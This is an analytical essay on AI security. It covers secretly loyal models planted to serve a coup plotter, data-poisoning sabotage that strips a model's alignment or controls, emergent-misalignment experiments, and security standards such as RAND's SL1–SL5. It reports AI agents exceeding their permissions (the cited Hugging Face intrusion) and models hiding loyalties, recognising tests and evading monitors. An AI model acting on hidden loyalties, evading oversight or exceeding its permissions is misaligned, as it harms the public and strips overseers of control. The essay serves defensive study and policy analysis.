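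People already review very little of what AI systems do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. Only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, so people read at most about one in a million. This figure doesn't measure how well the automated monitors work or how carefully people test a finished model. However, a company that relies on AI to monitor AI is vulnerable if the same attacker has tampered with both.

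Forethought expects inserting the first secret loyalty to be the hardest step, because other models might detect and oppose it. Once secretly loyal systems have spread through the development process, they would help hide later tampering. A company leader could make that first step easier by replacing staff with AI systems that openly obey the leader, then ordering those systems to build secretly loyal successors.

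A secret loyalty has to survive every handover from one generation of AI to the next. If each generation has an 80 per cent chance of passing it on undetected, it has about a 33 per cent chance of surviving five handovers (0.8⁵). If the chance rises to 99 per cent for the last three handovers, because secretly loyal systems now do the checking, the overall chance is about 62 per cent (0.8² × 0.99³). A developer therefore gains most from careful checks early in the chain, while it still has people or independent systems to carry them out.

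There is some evidence that such a handover is possible. The *Research Agenda* cites experiments in which one model's behavioural traits passed to another through training data, even after researchers filtered the data. These experiments fall well short of showing a model deliberately arranging its successor's loyalties and hiding what it has done. Pistillo and colleagues describe a similar chain for models that develop harmful goals by accident, but they too present it as a possible risk.

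### How loyal systems could carry out a coup

Coup plotters today need some soldiers to join them and others not to stop them. Forethought argues that fully autonomous weapons and robots could remove this need. If these machines were secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, they could pass the military's tests, serve normally for years and then obey that person's order to seize the government. Testing them when the military buys them might be too late, because secretly loyal AI systems could have designed them to pass.

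A coup wouldn't require fully automated armed forces. Forethought gives examples of very small groups that overthrew governments, including 60 troops in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and ten soldiers in Ghana in 1981. They succeeded because the rest of the army didn't intervene, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion or a belief that the coup had wide support. These are weak precedents for an established democracy, where coups are rare and soldiers generally expect one another to defend the constitution.

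AI might weaken that expectation even without robots. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most officers rely on the same AI system for strategic advice. The plotters hack it and use it to tell everyone that the coup already has broad military support, so nobody resists. A secret loyalty would give the plotters the same control without a hack.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not in itself a catastrophe. Anyone who claims it is must explain why the usual means of correction would fail. Forethought argues that many of these means depend on people refusing to cooperate. Officials can resign, as senior US Justice Department officials did in 1973 when President Nixon ordered them to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. Soldiers can disobey, and workers can strike. If AI systems did these people's jobs, a ruler could keep governing without their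 cooperation, perhaps indefinitely.

This explains well why such a coup would be hard to reverse, but it assumes that AI has already replaced people across the government and the armed forces. Forethought expects militaries to be cautious about automation, but worries that a war or an arms race would make them less so. If only some units used machines loyal to the coup's leaders, human soldiers could still fight back, and other countries or rival companies might help them.

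### The three conditions

Banerjee argues that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if the attacker can train it into the model as intended, the model can hide it, and the model is able and well placed to act on it.

He thinks attackers can meet the training condition already, or will soon. The model has to understand what its principal wants, and the training must not have wider effects that reveal the loyalty. In one well-known experiment, models trained on insecure code became malicious in general, even claiming that AI should enslave humans. An attacker who wanted a few subtle favours for a dictator would not want a model that openly endorsed violence. But the narrow loyalties in published experiments, including those of Lamerton and Roger, worked without such side effects.

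Those results don't settle the question for a loyalty that is always active and lets the model choose its actions. A comment on *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that subtly favouring someone is very different from planning strategically on their behalf. The goal itself is also vague. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* asks whether a loyal model should follow its principal's instructions or values, and what it should do when these change or conflict.

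The principal therefore takes a risk too. If it is very hard to give an AI system the intended goals, a would-be dictator might hand power to systems that turn out to have other goals, and both the principal and the developer would lose. This ought to deter a cautious person, but according to the same essay, many attackers would probably accept a 90 per cent risk of that outcome for a 10 per cent chance of a loyal superintelligence.

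Banerjee is least certain about concealment. A developer can read a model's written reasoning and deny it any unmonitored way to communicate, whereas human spies can think in private and meet their contacts out of sight. Banerjee compares the model to a spy permanently connected to a brain scanner while a team watches for suspicious thoughts. He doesn't expect the developer's advantage to last if models become much more capable than the people and tools watching them.

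Recent evidence suggests that behavioural tests are already becoming less reliable. Pistillo and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. They also say that standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models deliberately trained to be misaligned. Those models were not loyal to anyone in particular, so this is only indirect evidence about secret loyalties. A secretly loyal model may be easier to expose, because it probably needs some way to recognise the person it serves, and investigators could pose as that person to see how it responds.

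Banerjee thinks an AI might be able to act on a secret loyalty once it could automate AI research, persuade people far better than any human can, or control robots and other physical systems. He expects automated research to come first and to matter most, because a model could pass on its loyalty and wait until it had real leverage. He considers the persuasion threshold speculative. Finke and Casper cite experiments in which AI persuaded people more effectively than human experts did, but convincing a security team that an obviously suspicious model is harmless would be much harder. Physical control may take longest.

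AI models are already entering institutions where a secretly loyal model could help someone seize power. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey in which 64 per cent of American federal employees used AI daily or several times a week, and the *Research Agenda* says that frontier models support military targeting. People can still reject these systems' advice, so a loyal model in these roles would have influence but not command. The condition is therefore only partly met, because Davidson's route depends most on command.

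### Why deliberate loyalties may be easier to stop

Accidental misalignment, in which a model develops harmful goals that nobody intended, could also lead AI systems to deceive their developers and take power. Banerjee argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against, and gives five reasons.

The method used to instil a secret loyalty might reveal how to detect it. A developer could repeat the attacker's procedure on a test model, study the traces it leaves and look for them in other models. Accidental misalignment offers no such procedure to repeat. The attacker will also often want to check that the loyalty works, and defenders might find the same check. Banerjee calls this a weak argument, because it shows only that a method of detection might exist, not that one is likely to.

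He also expects attackers to have an AI system do the technical research, because most people would find it too difficult alone. They would have to tell the system what they wanted in fairly plain language. A company could therefore monitor its staff's conversations with its AI systems, which should be easier than understanding everything a far more capable AI does. But this only works if the company records everyone's conversations, including those of executives who may have the authority to switch the recording off.

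Secret loyalties are also unlikely to be the same at every company. Suppose three companies each have an independent 5 per cent chance that a particular principal has corrupted their models. The chance that all three are corrupt is 0.05³, or about 0.01 per cent, so a government could use their models to check one another. Accidental misalignment, however, could have the same cause at all three companies, and the chance that all three have misaligned models might then be close to 5 per cent.

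Catching an attacker once may also end the threat from that attacker. A company can dismiss an employee who plants a secret loyalty in a model and retrain the model with more confidence, and prosecutors can charge the employee. The prospect of punishment may deter others. If a model becomes misaligned by accident, there is nobody to punish, and the next training run may produce the same problem.

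Finally, testers can list the likely principals, whereas nobody can list all the harmful goals that a model might develop by accident. Banerjee counts about 25 high-priority principals, mainly senior officials in rival states, officials in the United States and allied countries who might misuse such a model, and the heads of AI companies. Including every insider with access to the training systems would add 500 to 2,000 lower-priority people.

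A short list also keeps false alarms manageable. If each test has a 1 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a loyalty, and the errors are independent, testing for 25 principals has about a 22 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^25), while testing for 2,000 would produce about 20 on average. Investigators could follow up one doubtful result thoroughly, but 20 might overwhelm them. Accidental loyalties make this worse, because a test could correctly find that a model favours its company's chief executive when no one had planted that loyalty.

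Banerjee admits that the comparison between companies stops working if one attacker gets into all of them, or if one company pulls so far ahead that no other model can check its work. He thinks such a lead is more likely than not. Davidson has estimated a 40 per cent chance that the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated would bring three years of progress at recent rates. A competitor four months behind might then be unable to spot a loyalty in the leader's systems. Such a lead would also make the loyalty most useful to its principal.

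Banerjee calls defence against secret loyalties "strictly easier", which seems too strong. The essay comparing loyal models with other schemers points out that an attacker can study a company's defences and adapt to them, whereas ordinary training does not deliberately work around them. A loyal model also starts with an ally, its principal, who may have money, authority and other loyal systems, while a misaligned model would have to persuade or deceive people into helping it. But a loyal model has to keep its principal alive and preserve much of what that person values, so it has a strong reason to avoid human extinction, and the more likely catastrophe is a dictatorship.

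### A company leader or a foreign state

Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the most dangerous potential principals. Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the attackers most likely to corrupt AI systems. These views are compatible because Banerjee and Aarne consider every kind of tampering, including backdoors meant only to damage a rival, while Forethought considers who could use an AI's secret loyalty to take over a country.

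Company leaders have better access, and Banerjee expects senior executives to be among the last people AI replaces. Leaders may also find it easier to use the power they gain, since they already have domestic allies and legitimate reasons to deal with the government. As AI takes over the research, they will depend less on staff who might expose them.

To create a sophisticated secret loyalty in a company's AI, a foreign state would probably need an insider or lasting access to the company's systems, as Banerjee and Aarne doubt that poisoning public data would be precise enough. Banerjee expects several states to have covert insiders at the leading companies by the time AI research is automated. Forethought adds that a few such insiders could achieve a lot with support from their government's hackers and researchers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), an earlier Apollo Research report, also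 warns that insiders or outsiders who gain access to a company's AI system could enable a coup.

A state that planted a secret loyalty in another country's AI systems might have little use for an open coup, because citizens and soldiers would have an obvious reason to resist a government installed by a foreign power. The state might prefer to keep the loyalty hidden and use the systems to spy, weaken weapons or steer official advice. It could also back a domestic politician who did not know where the help was coming from.

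Company leaders and foreign states also call for different defences. Buying AI from several companies protects a government against a leader who controls only one of them, but it protects less well against a state with agents in all of them. Prosecution may deter an executive, but a foreign intelligence service can replace an agent who is caught.

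## Sabotage that causes loss of control

A secretly loyal model has to serve its principal reliably, which is hard to arrange. An attacker who only wants the model to stop obeying its developers has a simpler task. Braun argued in 2025 that this would be enough for a catastrophe, even at a company whose weights nobody can steal. His argument has six steps:

1. A company protects its AGI so well that even the strongest states can't copy the weights.
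2. It still has to let in large amounts of outside data for training and experiments.
3. The AGI is capable of acting against its developers.
4. Only two things prevent this: the AGI's alignment, meaning that it pursues what its developers intend, and the controls around it.
5. An attacker can use the incoming data to weaken whichever of these the company relies on.
6. The AGI then does the damage by itself.

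Braun uses "AGI" for a system that makes research at a leading AI company ten times faster. In October 2026, METR estimated that AI had doubled the speed of research at Anthropic, so the argument concerns future systems. In an earlier post, *Dan Braun's Shortform*, he pointed out that controls around a dangerous model are little help once someone steals it. His later argument is bleaker because it assumes the company has prevented theft.

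### Data in and data out

A company can limit outgoing data so tightly that stealing a model would take years, because copies of the model can stay inside and the results of most experiments are small. Incoming data is harder to limit, and a saboteur may need very little of it. The best-known experiment on damaging a model's alignment used 6,000 training examples. If they averaged 300 tokens each, the set would be about 7 megabytes, and the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments were smaller still. Any limit loose enough for ordinary research would let that much through. The company therefore has to judge the content of incoming data, whereas a limit on outgoing data works whatever the data contains.

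The asymmetry doesn't by itself make sabotage easy, because the company has some advantages. A theft can't be undone once the copy is complete, but a poisoned file does no harm until someone trains on it, so the company can hold incoming data for weeks and screen it first. Tight limits on outgoing traffic also make it hard for a saboteur without an insider to find out whether an attack has worked.

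### If the AGI is already misaligned

If the company suspected that its AGI would act against it, the company would rely on AI control, which means measures such as monitoring and restricted permissions that are meant to keep a model safe even if it is trying to subvert its developers. An attacker could sabotage these safeguards. An AGI that was working against the company would be a powerful ally on the inside, because it would also benefit if they failed.

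A misaligned AGI might defeat its controls without any outside help. Models well short of AGI have already acted beyond their permissions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If an AGI's controls have a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year without sabotage and a 15 per cent chance with it, sabotage triples the risk. If they have a 50 per cent chance of failing anyway, sabotage that adds the same ten percentage points raises the risk by only a fifth. Sabotage therefore matters most, in relative terms, at a company whose controls are otherwise good.

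### If the AGI is aligned

Braun thinks an aligned AGI may be even harder to protect from outside sabotage, because a company that trusts its system will probably place fewer controls on it. The attacker would only have to make the AGI misaligned. Braun expects a capable attacker to find this much easier to do to one running copy than stealing the weights, because current alignment methods are weak and simple jailbreaks work easily. But a jailbreak affects one conversation and leaves the weights unchanged, so it is weak evidence that an attacker could do lasting damage.

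Whether the aligned case is worse depends on three probabilities. Let a be the chance that the attacker undoes the alignment, g the chance that the lighter controls then fail, and c the chance that an attack defeats the full controls around a misaligned AGI. The aligned AGI is the easier target if

a × g > c

With a at 30 per cent, g at 60 per cent and c at 10 per cent, an attack on the aligned system succeeds 18 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for the misaligned one. If the company kept full controls around its aligned AGI, and they were as likely to fail as in the misaligned case, the figure would drop to 3 per cent. Braun's claim is therefore mainly a prediction that companies will relax their controls around aligned AGI. It also applies only to outside attacks, since a misaligned AGI is dangerous even if nobody attacks it.

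An aligned AGI might also report tampering it noticed, while a misaligned one would have a reason to keep quiet. If the attacker had subverted only one copy, the other copies might report that copy. This protection is uncertain, because the agents in the Hugging Face incident followed one another's lead without much suspicion.

### The insecure code experiment

The best evidence that alignment is easy to undo comes from a 2025 study by Jan Betley and colleagues. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), describes the design. Betley's team trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users in these examples hadn't asked for flawed code, and the answers didn't mention the flaws.

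The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as how to make money quickly. It sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice, although its new training data contained nothing like this. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions registered in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to the model's general behaviour.

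Betley's team also trained models on two comparison sets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure answers, but to users who had asked for them for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither set caused broad misbehaviour in the original tests, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it. The researchers suggested that the model was learning from the malicious intent that the unrequested flaws implied.

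### What later studies found

Wang's team reproduced the result and got the same effect from bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer.

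Later experiments gave a wide range of rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8 per cent after training on bad medical advice, 34.5 per cent after bad financial advice and 27.3 per cent after bad sports advice. The studies used different questions and standards, so these figures can't be compared directly with the original ones.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. In one test, models completed a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship after training on secure code, but about threatening the person with a gun and shooting them after training on insecure code. Models that started out better aligned tended to worsen more. If both trends continue, an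 aligned AGI might be especially vulnerable, but 12 models provide little evidence about how a very different system would respond.

Smaller models can also become misaligned if the training data is different. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40 per cent of the time. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) partly explain this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They found that the same content had about half the effect, on average, when it was presented as code instead of advice.

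Even harmless data can produce some misalignment. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) reports misalignment rates of 5.9 and 4.5 per cent after training on odd but benign preferences. These are close to some rates that other researchers got from malicious data, so it is risky to read a low rate as a sign that the model has learned to be malicious. Harmless data still matters to a company worried about sabotage, because a filter that looks for malicious content would miss it.

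### Why narrow training spreads

Researchers disagree about the cause. Wang and colleagues think that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains, and that bad examples strengthen the villainous ones. They found a pattern of internal activity that was stronger in the misaligned models, and called it a "toxic persona". In Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues' *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), adjusting single patterns of this kind made aligned models misbehave up to 62 per cent of the time, and returned misaligned models almost to normal.

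Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, argues instead that the new training erodes earlier alignment, so the model reverts towards its original behaviour. He found that the original and misaligned versions of a model assigned similar probabilities to a harmful answer, while the aligned version assigned it a much lower one. But Wang's team also produced misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, which is hard to explain by the loss of such training alone.

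In all 12 of Li and colleagues' experiments, the misbehaviour was strongest on questions that the original model represented as similar to the new training data, and it weakened as that similarity decreased. They therefore reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character.

These explanations have different consequences for Braun's argument. If alignment is a thin layer, a saboteur may be able to remove it without designing a replacement. But if the damage stays close to the training data, a saboteur can't count on the AGI turning against its developers in general.

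### How far the damage can be reversed

Wang and colleagues almost completely removed the misalignment by training the model on about 120 examples of secure code. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving a misalignment rate of 0.5 per cent. They warn that this applies only to the kind of misalignment they studied. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned an average of 93 per cent of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so a developer who tests regularly and stops training early can often avoid it.

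Some of the apparent repairs were incomplete. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained misaligned models on 10,000 examples of good behaviour, and the models then passed the standard tests. But when the researchers told a repaired GPT-4o to format its answers like the original code examples, it misbehaved 0.41 per cent of the time, about ten times its rate on the standard questions.

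A saboteur would probably mix bad examples with good ones, which can also hide the damage. In the same study, GPT-4o models trained on a mixture containing 20 per cent insecure code almost never misbehaved on ordinary questions, but misbehaved in 22.3 per cent of answers in the code format. An AGI used mainly for programming might meet such conditions constantly. But a company that knew about this effect could test for it under the same conditions. Wang's team also saw the toxic persona strengthen when only 5 per cent of the data was bad, before their ordinary tests found anything.

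### From a bad chatbot to a rogue AGI

These experiments are good evidence that a small amount of training can damage a model's alignment, but much weaker evidence that a saboteur could create a dangerous AGI. The researchers chose the training data themselves, while Braun's attacker has to get training data past a company's checks. A chatbot that praises Nazis is also easy to notice. To cause a catastrophe, a sabotaged AGI would have to hide its new aims and pursue them competently over a long period.

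In one of Wang's experiments, a model trained to cheat on programming tasks scored zero on the main misalignment test, yet it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. Standard tests might therefore miss the changes that matter most, though the experiment did not show the model carrying out a long-term plan.

The limits on outgoing data would also make it hard for a rogue AGI to copy itself out of the building. It would have to do its damage through the work it gave people, through the successor models it helped to train, or by weakening the limits themselves. One reply to Braun's earlier post describes an AI running unmonitored inside the company with full permissions, which would be dangerous even if the AI never escaped. Braun's first step makes this harder, but doesn't rule it out.

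### Who would want this

The main objection is that few attackers want an outcome that also endangers them. A thief gains a valuable model, but someone who causes a loss of control may become one of its victims. Let r be the chance that sabotage leads to a loss of control, G the attacker's gain if it doesn't, and L the attacker's own loss if it does. An attacker who weighs only these will go ahead if

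(1 − r) × G > r × L

If an attacker would lose 100 times as much from a loss of control as it would gain from the sabotage, the attack is worthwhile only when the chance of causing a loss of control is below about 1 per cent. An attacker that puts that chance at 0.5 per cent will go ahead even if the true figure is 10 per cent, so sabotage could cause a catastrophe that nobody wanted.

Sabotage would most plausibly cause loss of control by accident, when it was meant only to delay a rival. Betley and colleagues discovered by accident that training a model to write insecure code can make it misaligned in other ways, an effect called emergent misalignment. A state that wanted a rival's coding agent to write insecure software could produce the same effect unintentionally. Skilled saboteurs do misjudge their tools. The attackers behind the Triton malware, for example, accidentally shut down the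 plant they had infiltrated. Still, a state could test the sabotage on its own model first, and the victim might notice the misbehaviour before it became dangerous. The argument also applies only to attacks on the model or its safeguards, since cutting a data centre's power doesn't change the AI's goals.

A state might also knowingly accept the risk that its sabotage causes loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage when a government believes it will lose nearly everything if a rival succeeds, and such a government has little more to lose from a rogue AGI. It would still have reason to prefer an attack that simply stopped the project, so it would be more likely to act recklessly, but loss of control would not be its aim.

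Other states may underrate the danger. Commenters on Braun's earlier post suggest that some actors may not see why AI control is in their own interest, and that Russia, North Korea or skilled individual hackers could cause a catastrophe through "foolishness and selfishness". Commenters also suggest that thieves would steal the safety methods along with the model, because they wouldn't want to lose control of it either. A government that is sceptical about AGI may doubt both that AI could ever escape control and that a rival's project is worth attacking.

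Apocalyptic groups are the clearest exception to the objection, because the danger would not deter them. But few groups have both the wish and the means to cause loss of control, just as few have both the wish and the means to steal AI for mass killing. Most terrorists are not apocalyptic. Banerjee and Aarne list their aims as advancing a political cause, holding territory and surviving as organisations, and human extinction would defeat all three. An employee with apocalyptic beliefs would be more dangerous than an outside group, since the employee might already have access.

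Braun expects theft to attract more interest, but he thinks that once companies have reasonable security, people worried about rogue AI should be more concerned about sabotage because it is the easier attack. Twenty theft attempts with a 1 per cent chance each and two sabotage attempts with a 10 per cent chance each would produce the same expected number of successes, 0.2. The weaker motive for sabotage therefore reduces the risk considerably, but it would be a decisive objection only if sabotage were also difficult.

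### The premise that matters most

Braun's conclusion depends most on his fifth step, that an attacker can use incoming data to undo an AGI's alignment or controls, and especially on whether the attacker could do this without the company noticing. A single reckless attacker would be enough if this were easy, but even a determined state would fail if companies reliably caught it. Experiments have shown that such damage is possible and that standard tests can miss it, but not that an outsider could inflict it on a well-guarded frontier model. Banerjee and Aarne propose that the American government organise exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models, which would be close to a direct test.

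## How far protection falls short, and what it costs

An attack's chance of success depends as much on the company's defences as on the attacker. RAND sorts these defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which adds measures to those of the levels below it. A system at a given level should stop attackers in the operational capacity tier with the same number.

| Level | Should stop | Typical measures |
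|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates, basic security training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, logs of all sensitive access, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people for sensitive actions, decoy systems |
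| SL4 | Most operations by capable states | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the strongest states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical verification of key hardware |

Confidential computing, listed under SL4, keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip.

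A company can reach SL1 largely by using modern cloud services and standard security products. SL2 means applying the industry's best practices everywhere, but it doesn't cover insiders. RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. SL3 assumes that an attacker already has some unexpected access, so the company sharply reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights. At SL4 the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. At SL5 it keeps the weights on an isolated network except when the model is serving users.

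RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped half of the attacks that reached it, 25 per cent would get through two layers, about 6 per cent through four and 0.4 per cent through eight. Real layers are rarely this independent, since one administrator may control several.

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, argued over the details of SL3, and disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others said no system could ever seriously hinder the strongest states' top operations.

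RAND points to successful attacks on American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. These breaches weaken the optimists' case, but they don't prove the pessimists right, because breaking into some part of a large organisation is easier than stealing from its best-protected system.

The experts also disagreed about individual measures. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the company limits access to a few dozen people at most, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. Some thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful and cheap, while others expected them to do little good and badly disrupt legitimate work. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was valuable, although it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

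### A standard for the highest level

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out more detailed requirements for SL5. It is a first draft, dated March, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that worked with security staff from leading AI companies. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

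Under the draft, a company would do its most sensitive AI work on a network with no outside connections. Within this network, "weight enclaves", each confined to one site, would hold the most valuable weights and the machines that use them. Hardware at the edge of an enclave would tightly limit outgoing data, and only tested and signed code could run inside. At least two people with the highest clearance would have to be present in the secure areas, where wireless devices would be forbidden.

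This design suits a company that uses its best model mainly for its own research. It doesn't cover how to offer the same model to millions of online customers, a problem RAND also left to future research. The draft postpones most ordinary security controls, the exact limits on outgoing data, and measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI.

Some requirements depend on technology that does not yet exist. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the computer's main processor for part of this protection, and commercial chip makers do not promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. Current chips also can't stop an attacker from combining several permitted operations to smuggle data out. Thiergart and colleagues urge companies to approach chip makers early, because such features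 take years to develop.

It is also uncertain whether encryption can protect long-distance links between sites against the strongest states. The draft forbids direct network links between enclaves and requires companies to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several data centres.

The largest gap in defences against sabotage is that no method reliably detects poisoned data. Thiergart and colleagues require companies to screen everything that comes in, but acknowledge that the best available methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

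### Protecting a model from tampering

RAND's security levels target theft, but some of the measures also help against sabotage. Limiting who can reach the weights also limits who can alter them, and SL3 includes frequent comparisons of company systems with a trusted configuration. But a company could adopt every measure in RAND's SL5 benchmark and still train its model on poisoned web pages.

Some defences against theft could make destruction easier. For SL5, RAND recommends that nobody be able to recover a lost encryption key, because a thief could exploit the recovery system. If a saboteur destroyed the key, the weights would be unreadable. Keeping fewer copies of the weights also helps a saboteur, who has fewer to destroy.

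A company can protect a model's weights from tampering by signing the checkpoints it saves during training. A program calculates a short digital fingerprint of each file, and the company signs the fingerprint with a secret key. Before loading a file, a machine recalculates the fingerprint and checks the signature. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so a doctored file fails the check unless the attacker can also use the key. If two people must approve each signature, a single insider can't sign a doctored file.

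A signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since the company signed it. If poisoned data has already corrupted the model, the company will sign the corrupted version. The company therefore also needs a record of each training document's fingerprint, its source and when it was used in training. A typical fingerprint takes up 32 bytes, so the fingerprints of 10 billion documents would fill 320 gigabytes, less than one copy of a large model. Saving a one-terabyte model after each of 100,000 training steps would take 100,000 terabytes.

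A record of the data used to train each model can't identify poisoned data by itself. But if investigators later find a bad source, they can use the record to see which models were trained on it and which checkpoints are still clean.

Under the draft SL5 standard, incoming data would wait in a separate area while automated filters checked it, and people would review what the filters flagged. Suppose a company screens 1 billion documents and the filters wrongly flag one in a thousand. Reviewing those 1 million documents at 500 a day would take 2,000 working days, which is presumably why the draft allows companies to review a sample. If the filters caught 90 per cent of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 to get through could plant 2,500. Companies would have to record which filter version screened which data, so that they could screen it again when filters improved.

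Audits of the finished model are a further safeguard. Scanners have found many planted backdoors but missed others, and some audits missed the loyalties that Lamerton and Roger planted. To learn how far to trust a clean result, a company could have a separate team secretly plant behaviours in test models. If the auditors found 18 of 20 planted behaviours, a clean result would be fairly reassuring, although a real attacker might hide the behaviour better. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires signatures on the code that runs in an enclave, but it has no similar rule for checkpoints and doesn't require audits for hidden behaviour.

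### What companies promise and what outsiders have found

Companies' published commitments fall well short of SL5. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy for its ASL-3 security standard, which was supposed to make the company "highly protected" against most attempts to steal weights. The standard covered criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods, but not states that develop new methods for a particular target. Anthropic expected to need protection against theft by states later, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically.

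The review criticised Anthropic for giving only a vague estimate of the resources it would devote to security and no measurable threshold for success. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so these passages are evidence of what it had promised by the end of 2025.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI had promised less, according to *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's 2024 report. Nevo found that DeepMind planned only Security Level 2 (SL2) for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI's framework contained no concrete security measures for a model that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo was working from early 2025 versions of both companies' documents, and either company may have changed its plans since.

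The companies are difficult to compare. In a later RAND report, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) found that the companies referred to different outside standards and set different thresholds for adding protection.

In November 2026 Reuters published the most detailed account of security inside one of these companies, carried by The Indian Express. Five people familiar with OpenAI said staff had been raising concerns with its leaders and board since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. These employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Some came to think management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

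Their main complaint was that too many people could see sensitive information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could also read details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it. Three people also said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

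OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said the shared repository doesn't contain model weights, that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. Two people familiar with the matter said the company had begun to change its approach, and one of them said a senior executive had moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work in August. After Reuters asked for comment, OpenAI announced another internal "security sprint".

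The employees' accounts are anonymous and partly about the past, and OpenAI has an interest in defending itself, but outsiders have confirmed part of the problem. In July three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used an Anthropic model to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, then reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks. Three people are far fewer than RAND's OC3 tier assumes, so the systems they reached were probably below SL3 at the time, though the weights may have been much better protected.

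Anthropic had a similar incident in late October, when a start-up called Cathedral Systems said it had hacked into the company and reached Slack channels where staff discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic user account records. It is unclear from the two accounts how sensitive the material was. In January 2026, a jury convicted the Google engineer whom prosecutors had charged in 2024 with stealing AI secrets.

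These cases are good evidence that companies struggle to protect the know-how behind their models, but they don't show whether a state could copy the weights or alter a model without anyone noticing.

### What stronger security costs

Strong security slows research. The draft SL5 standard bans interactive coding inside weight enclaves, so researchers couldn't change a program and run it again immediately. Fixing a faulty experiment in ten quick attempts might normally take an afternoon, but it would take two working weeks if each attempt needed a day of testing and approval. The draft reduces the delay by letting experiments that don't need the protected weights run elsewhere on the isolated network, with fewer restrictions.

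The restrictions would especially affect safety researchers. They often need direct access to a model's weights to study its internal workings, and the draft confines such work to the enclaves. Many methods for finding backdoors also examine internal activity, so a rule meant to protect the model could delay the people checking whether somebody has already tampered with it.

Outside evaluators would have even more difficulty. They would need an escort in the secure areas unless they had the highest clearance, and any code they wanted to run on the protected weights would have to be tested and signed first. A company might respond by allowing fewer outside checks or by letting evaluators only send prompts and read the answers, which is of limited use for finding a hidden trigger. Staff with the highest clearance would also accept restrictions on later employment, which might discourage them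 from joining an outside evaluator.

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would also cost tens of billions of dollars, and proposes that the American government own them. He recommends developing the tools for SL5 now but not necessarily using them all, so that security work doesn't slow AI development until the threat justifies it. This would preserve the option of SL5 but would not protect the models that companies run in the meantime.

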